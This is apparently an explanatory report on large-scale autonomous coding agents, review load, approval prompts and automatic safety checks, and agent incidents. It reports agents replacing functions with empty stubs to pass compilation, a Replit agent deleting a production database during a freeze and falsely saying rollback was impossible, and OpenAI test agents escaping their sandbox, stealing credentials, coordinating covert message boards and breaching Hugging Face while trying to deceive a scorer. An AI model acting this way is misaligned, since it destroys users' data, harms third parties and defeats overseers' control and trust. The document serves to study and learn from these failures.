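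While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel was one large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Running 16 agents was no more useful than running one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem had to involve the selected files, and the program could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC. If one of 256 selected files causes the failure, halving the group each time finds it in eight more builds. Because the selections were random, different agents found different bugs.

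Some files worked separately but failed when paired. Simple halving can miss these pairs because it may put the two files in different halves, and then both halves work. Carlini used a more systematic method called delta debugging to find them.

### What $20,000 bought

The agents ran nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. They produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as programs such as SQLite and FFmpeg. It passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The model generated 140 million tokens, about 1,400 for every line in the finished program, so most of its output was not part of the final code.

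Carlini also lists what the compiler can't do. One early step in starting Linux on x86 processors needs 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took more than 60, so it calls GCC for that step. The assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, and the demonstration used GCC's. The compiler fails on some projects, and the code it generates is less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations off. Compiler test suites mostly check whether programs give the right answers, which may be why the agents did better on correctness than on speed.

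Late in the project, new features and repairs often broke code that had worked, and Carlini concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that wrote it. Newer models may get further. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, the creator of the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified.

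### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs and builds JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote it in Zig, where programmers manage memory themselves, and they kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these bugs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating the 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for the translation. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his own employer's product.

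Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and saved the result as a guide for the agents. Agents then examined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table. He tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 Claude Code workflows assigned tasks to Sumner's agents, whereas Carlini's agents chose their own. For each file or group of errors, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed code that compiled without an error but would free a block of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

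Nobody approved individual commands, but Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days, read their output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the full run, for example, agents that shared a working folder began using Git commands that set aside or discarded one another's changes. Giving each agent its own folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner made four folders with 16 agents in each and banned the commands.

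### Sixteen thousand errors and a million checks

The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and the agents compiled nothing during that time. When Sumner had them resolve circular dependencies between parts of the program, about 16,000 compiler errors appeared. (This is Sumner's own figure; The Pragmatic Engineer gives 1,600.) The workflows grouped the errors by component and file and divided them among the agents.

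Some agents got rid of compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones instead of repairing them, much like the cheating on tests described earlier. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The next check was Bun's test suite, which was much harder to satisfy with empty functions. Bun's developers had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May 2026, after all the tests passed on six platforms and he confirmed that none had been skipped.

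| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Who chose the tasks | The agents | The workflows |
| Code | 100,000 lines | About 1 million lines added |
| Model cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Cost per line | About 20 cents | About 16 cents |
| Existing program to compare with | GCC | Bun in Zig |

Both projects suited headless work because an agent could check whether its code worked without asking anyone. The tests also split a huge job into pieces small enough for one agent, and a failing test gave it a place to start. But people had spent years writing GCC, the compiler test suites and Bun's tests, and the costs in the table exclude that work. A team starting a new kind of program would have to write its own tests first.

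### What Bun's tests missed

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, as in this simplified example:

```
assert(add_file(x));          // Zig: always adds the file
debug_assert!(add_file(x));   // Rust: does nothing in a release build
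```

Rust removes the second line, including the call that adds the file, from the version that users receive. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it stopped working in some projects, though it still worked in debug builds. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

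The translation also kept much of the old memory management. Rust code can use `unsafe` blocks, in which the programmer must guarantee some of what the compiler normally checks. An AI-generated audit by Bun (2026) counted 13,365 of these a week after the merge and found that most could be removed. In July, Sumner still counted about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarises a public report that even code marked as safe could produce invalid references to memory. The developers patched 36 reachable security issues in the week of the merge, according to *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), although some may have been in the Zig version too.

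The new version still seems to be an improvement for users. Sumner reports that it fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. When he built the same project 2,000 times in a row, memory use reached 609 MB, compared with 6,745 MB before. The company Prisma tested the port on its hosting service and also found that it helped, but warned that the unsafe code needed auditing and the translated code needed review. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy. Bun has since released it to everyone as version 1.4.

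*Lessons learned* (2026), an analysis its author compiled with AI agents, found no approving review by a person on the pull request. Sumner did read much of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. But reading a million lines at 400 lines an hour would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, so he mostly had to judge the process that produced the code.

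### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried a similar experiment with a web browser. According to Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the company first let agents of equal rank claim tasks through one shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents used a separate file for each task, so a forgotten claim would hold up only that task.

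Even with the locks replaced, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

Hundreds of agents worked on the browser for almost a week and wrote more than a million lines. Lin's account includes a screenshot but no test results, so it shows that many agents could keep adding code to the same project but gives little idea of how well the browser works. The judge's verdict is a model's opinion, not an objective test. The browser could have been tested objectively with the large public test suite that browser makers share, or by having an agent compare its pages with those of an existing browser.

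Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that he ran the browser himself and took screenshots. He was also impressed by a project in which one engineer directed a single agent for three days and got what Willison calls "a very solid basic renderer" from 20,000 lines, about a fiftieth of FastRender's code. The engineer could look at each page and tell the agent what was wrong, which may have made up for the lack of an automatic check. Willison expects a small team with AI help to produce a production-grade browser by 2029, so he evidently didn't think either project had done so.

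In another Cursor experiment, agents spent over three weeks moving the company's editor from one interface library to another. Lin reported that the result passed the existing automated tests, though it still needed careful review.

### Twice as many changes to review

People also struggle to keep up with smaller changes when there are enough of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

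Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI tools may not explain the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using colleagues in the same month to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods may understate a gain that grows with use.

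The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to produce in a given time, it now produces about 310. The number that no person reviews has risen from 11 to about 99, and the number with written human comments has risen from about 39 to 65. People are therefore doing a larger number of careful reviews, but these cover a much smaller share of the code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection.

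The researchers found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and authors weren't disproportionately likely to open bug fixes after AI-written changes. These measures are weak, though, because they miss security flaws, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. People may also take longer to find faults in code that nobody read closely.

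He and colleagues describe the productivity gains as an "upper envelope". The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new repositories and encouraged everyone to use AI, so most companies should expect smaller gains. The gain from adopting the tools was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. A company could still exceed 2.09 times, especially with models released since April. The caveat also applies only to the extra output. The harm from weaker review could be worse at a company with fewer tests or less experienced reviewers.

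Open-source projects show a similar pattern, at least among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and measured the share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author. Among what it calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents, that share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For other AI-written changes, the share was typically eight percentage points lower than for changes without detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

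Automated review may be a response to the extra work as well as a cause of less human review. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt it because they have more pull requests to handle. He et al. recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

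## Who approves a command: people, automatic checks and deleted data

A pull request can wait until someone reads it, but a command that deletes data takes effect as soon as it runs. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, one coding agent deleted a company's database, another deleted part of a service in Amazon's cloud, and a third deleted tens of thousands of a developer's files. The people working with at least the first two agents could have stopped them, but apparently weren't approving each step.

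### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software conference SaaStr, spent 12 days building a product with the agent on Replit, an online coding service. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to @IT, he told the agent 11 times not to change anything. Tom's Hardware reported that he discovered on the ninth day that the agent had deleted the live company database. The deletion destroyed more than 1,200 records. The agent had concluded that recreating the tables was the cleanest fix.

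The agent was doing development work, but it could also write to the production database, which held the real data. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and no permission rule enforced it. Lemkin was there to give instructions, but the agent didn't need his approval to run the command, so he could object only afterwards.

The agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that the rollback had worked.

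Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. The company began automatically separating development and production databases. Fortune (2025) reports that it also worked on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separation is the stronger remedy, because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if it misreads an instruction.

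### Kiro and the 13-hour outage

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending. The task was to fix a minor bug, according to @IT. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The service was interrupted for 13 hours.

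Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't require it. One senior employee said the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". Amazon said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither side has said whether the engineer saw a prompt for the deletion.

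Amazon published a reply blaming user error, not AI, for a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had contacted the company about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that a second incident was also user error and hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service, so the dispute may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

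The two explanations of the December outage can both be true, because the role allowed the deletion and Kiro used deletion as the fix. An engineer with the same role could have done the same, but would probably have looked for a smaller fix for a minor bug. Amazon now requires a colleague to review access to production systems, which addresses both causes.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) describes internal documents that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI wasn't the cause. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without Amazon's postmortems.

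### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the third incident, based on a developer's Reddit post that has since been deleted. The developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a mirror (a second copy) of a live project. The project's own script couldn't update the existing mirror, so the agent wrote a cleanup script based on an older copy. The script's safeguard for linked folders didn't protect the folders nested inside them.

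The script deleted 55,550 files. The agent had copied 7,332 from the older version, leaving a net loss of 48,218. The deleted files included parts of the folder where Git stores a project's history, so the developer couldn't use Git to restore the rest. The developer admitted to not using GitHub properly and had no other copy.

The agent reported the damage itself, in a message that began by telling the developer to stop and read it. The agent evidently had permission to delete files throughout the live project. The published account doesn't give the permission mode, so the developer may have approved the script or may never have seen an approval prompt.

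### What a prompt would have shown

An approval prompt that named the production database would probably have helped Lemkin, who had already said many times that he wanted no changes. A prompt to approve a cleanup script would have helped the developer with the mirror much less, because the developer would have had to read the script and notice that its safeguard didn't cover nested folders.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, some of which must also be among the 80, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on what the file contains. The study can't show how often prompts prevent harm, because users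 are less likely to report a deletion they stopped.

Users rarely refuse permission requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. They rejected plans more often, turning down 39% of those that the agent presented before starting work.

The high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. People may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design, but they have little to disagree with in a request to run the tests.

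Users also bypass permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules are very broad. Five percent of users allow any command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing any command.

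### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

To find out how well people review commands, Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. A research vendor recruited them for what it called a coding study and gave them a test environment to work in. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

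The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked the command, and subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
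| Automatic check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. People caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed, where a second reviewer is most useful.

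People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason, but if testers worked at their own pace, those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. To separate the two explanations, the vendor would have to randomize when the dangerous prompt appears and count the testers who stopped before reaching it.

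### Weaknesses of the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval couldn't harm them. They might have been more careful with a database their company depended on. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve a dangerous command without noticing the danger, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to an engineer working on a familiar production system.

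The automatic check's 89% is also less certain than the number of testers suggests. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If the vendor used nine equally often, for example, a check that always missed the same one would score 89%, and the result would depend on nine commands rather than 1,053.

The experiment also scored only responses to dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A useful comparison also needs the false-alarm rate. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, found at least one refusal in about 10% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals.

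Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

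These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they can't show which mode is safer overall. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. Serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and tasks. And since so many users have broad rules, some "manual" sessions probably included commands that no one reviewed. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

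Two outside companies tested the automatic check at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research used synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. The check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't. These attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without the check, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The test is more informative about the equivalent check in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded without that check and 5.83% with it. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

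Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because an agent that stops less often can do more work for customers. At companies that adopted auto mode, developers who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests, though more productive developers may have been quicker to adopt it.

### Independent evidence and replies

No one seems to have independently replicated the 1,053-person experiment. The closest outside evidence is *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one kind. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

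Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code weren't clearly more careful about its actions. Of those who closely read most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). This second gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

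The survey supports Anthropic's claim that approval becomes a habit, but it can't confirm the 13.6% figure because it relies on developers' memories of their own behavior. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can also be reasonable. Of the developers surveyed, 34% said they had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command, so people do catch some of these commands. The researchers list the effect of repeated prompts on attention as a hypothesis for future studies.

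*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed how products reduce the number of approval prompts. It found that they either trust the agent with more actions or rely on someone to configure a sandbox correctly. Screening each action by its risk seemed to offer both security and fewer interruptions, but the researchers found no product that did this. Anthropic's auto mode appears to be one. Anthropic released it as a preview two months before the paper and has since made it the default on several plans.

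Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, welcomed the clearer explanation but was concerned that the default also applies to people who have never thought about it. He had switched to auto mode himself in June, knowing what it did and accepting the consequences.

### When nobody can answer

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the new default applies to interactive sessions. A September version of the same documentation said that a headless run starts in manual mode unless its developer chooses another. In a headless run left in manual mode, the harness denies any action that would need approval, so an agent that has to install a package or change a file may be unable to finish its job.

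If the developer turns on auto mode, the check allows most of these actions. The run ends only after repeated refusals, so the agent can try alternatives first.

When an action fails, an agent can try an alternative that is worse. In one session at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. In a headless run, the same check could block the publication, but with no user to ask, the agent would have to find another option or stop without delivering the report.

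A designer can choose among several responses to a blocked action:

| Response | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent try something else | The run can often still succeed | The agent may leave the task half done or find a harmful alternative |
| End the run and record the refusal | Nothing further can go wrong | A false alarm wastes the whole run |
| Save the run and wait for a person | Someone with more information can decide | The work may stand still for hours |

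The right choice depends on the action. It makes sense for the agent to continue if it can't delete a temporary file, but to wait for approval before changing a production database. Ending every run at the first refusal would prevent too much useful work, since in the VeriGuard tests it left the agent with no completed tasks.

Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even in auto mode. People missed 86% of the dangerous commands in an experiment, but a request that arrives once a week and explains what will change is easier to judge than the sixtieth prompt of an afternoon. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people pay attention when they have something substantial to consider.

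The experiment also suggests that keeping approvals rare isn't enough, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. Amazon's peer review also has the advantage that the colleague who checks the change didn't start the task and isn't waiting for it to finish, though they still need to know what the command will do.

### Backups and actions that can be undone

Another approach is to run the command first and decide afterwards whether to keep its changes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace and runs each command in a sandbox. A separate automatic approver then receives a short report of what the command did. If the approver accepts the result, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

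For the developer with the mirror, such a report could have shown tens of thousands of deleted files while the originals were still intact. A person could use the same information. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (lists of the exact changes to each file) were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. On the first, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with the others. On the second, which the researchers built themselves, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of the harmless versions of the same tasks. The second benchmark hides the harmful behaviour inside the tools that a command uses. Hidden harm is a real problem, as `setup.py` illustrates, but testing for it also suits a system that, like Caper, watches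 what commands do.

Restoring a snapshot undoes only changes to what the snapshot covers. It can't recall an email or make a published password secret again. The AWS outage also shows that a reversible action can still do harm, because customers couldn't use the service properly until engineers finished the repair.

Backups protect data even when the person and the automatic check both make a mistake, but only if the agent can't delete them too. The developer with the mirror lost the project's history because it was in the same folder tree as the files. In 2026, a company founder who posts as lifeof_jer described a worse case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the Cursor editor took nine seconds to delete the company's production database and its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting provider.

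The safest backup is therefore in a separate account whose password the agent doesn't have. The agent, or the system it works on, may need permission to add new copies, but not to change or delete old ones. A team also has to test that it can restore the data and check how much recent work it would lose. If the last copy is from midnight and the agent deletes the database at noon, the backup won't contain that morning's orders.

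Replit's rollback restores the database but also reverses edits by the user and the agent, according to The Stack, so it can undo good work along with the damage. Lemkin got his data back because he didn't accept the agent's claim that this was impossible. An unattended agent that made the same mistake might start rebuilding the database from scratch and overwrite data that was still recoverable. After a destructive error, a headless harness should therefore stop the agent, preserve whatever remains and leave recovery to a person or a restore procedure the team has already tested.

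## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. Unlike the agents in the last section, which had permission to reach the data they deleted, these agents got into systems that nobody had allowed them to use. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents were responsible.

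Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were involved. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and the safety research group Redwood Research.

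### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a particular vulnerability, which it must exploit to retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

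About 95% of the agents in the breach ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating had made METR's time-horizon measurement unreliable.

Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents' budgets also far exceeded what OpenAI's products allow, and agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to join the discussion.

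Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a shared package store that OpenAI ran on its internal network and that could fetch packages from outside. Their isolation from the internet and from one another therefore depended on Artifactory.

### Warnings from May to July

Agents had been misusing the store for weeks. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and others began to answer such notes. On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the store.

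A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store and made it unavailable. OpenAI then found the administrator accounts, rebuilt the store, removed the credential the agents had shared and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

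Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some could have led to an earlier response. The leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand at the time that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. As a result, the repair addressed the security flaw but left the agents able to find another way to communicate.

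### From the first message to OpenAI's discovery

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 9 July | They take over a sandbox that another organisation rents from the cloud company Modal, and use it as a base |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal more credentials |
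| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop the test |
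| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean.

The attack slowed before Hugging Face ended it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, but don't know what it was. The decline therefore isn't evidence that the agents chose to stop.

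OpenAI found out about the breach almost by accident, when it came across stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating the attack on its own systems. It contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked, but Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

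Hugging Face detected the attack with help from language models that sort its security alerts. Its investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attacks. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an emergency. Running it on one's own computers also keeps stolen passwords in the logs from going to another company.

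### How the agents came to work together

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. These agents were already cooperating on ways to cheat, so an agent working alone might have behaved differently.

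Nobody had appointed an orchestrator, but one agent with a large budget took on much of that role. It sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its work on, so nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that began with it. The agents also developed rules for claiming jobs and vetoing risky steps. Carlini's 16 agents had used lock files for a similar purpose, but he had set up that system for them.

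The rules didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object, then went ahead when none did. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through the sandbox the agents had taken over. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed, although agents on the board were already using stolen access.

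Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. They ran experiments that could crash their containers or destroy their targets, often when they had little budget left, and the others learned from the results. This would surprise a designer who assumes that each agent pursues only its own score. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have, though the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied.

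OpenAI traces the cooperation to training. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases agents without the tool had improvised their own channels and earned rewards for it. Training had also rewarded agents for getting around broken tasks. One agent had to save a social media post with a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward.

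This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased during one of the model's training runs. But that evidence comes from OpenAI's own review of past runs, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose.

### What the agents were looking for

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents that attacked the dataset host during a test were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report mostly describes the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

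*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for the intended attack. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly because they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs there would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

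To study motives, the investigators had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration without a definite aim | 44 |
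| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the first two reasons. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, about 60 were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. These categories overlap, because a record of another agent's attempt could contain both a solution and evidence of how the scorer had treated it. Moving 15 agents from the first group to the second would make the groups about equal.

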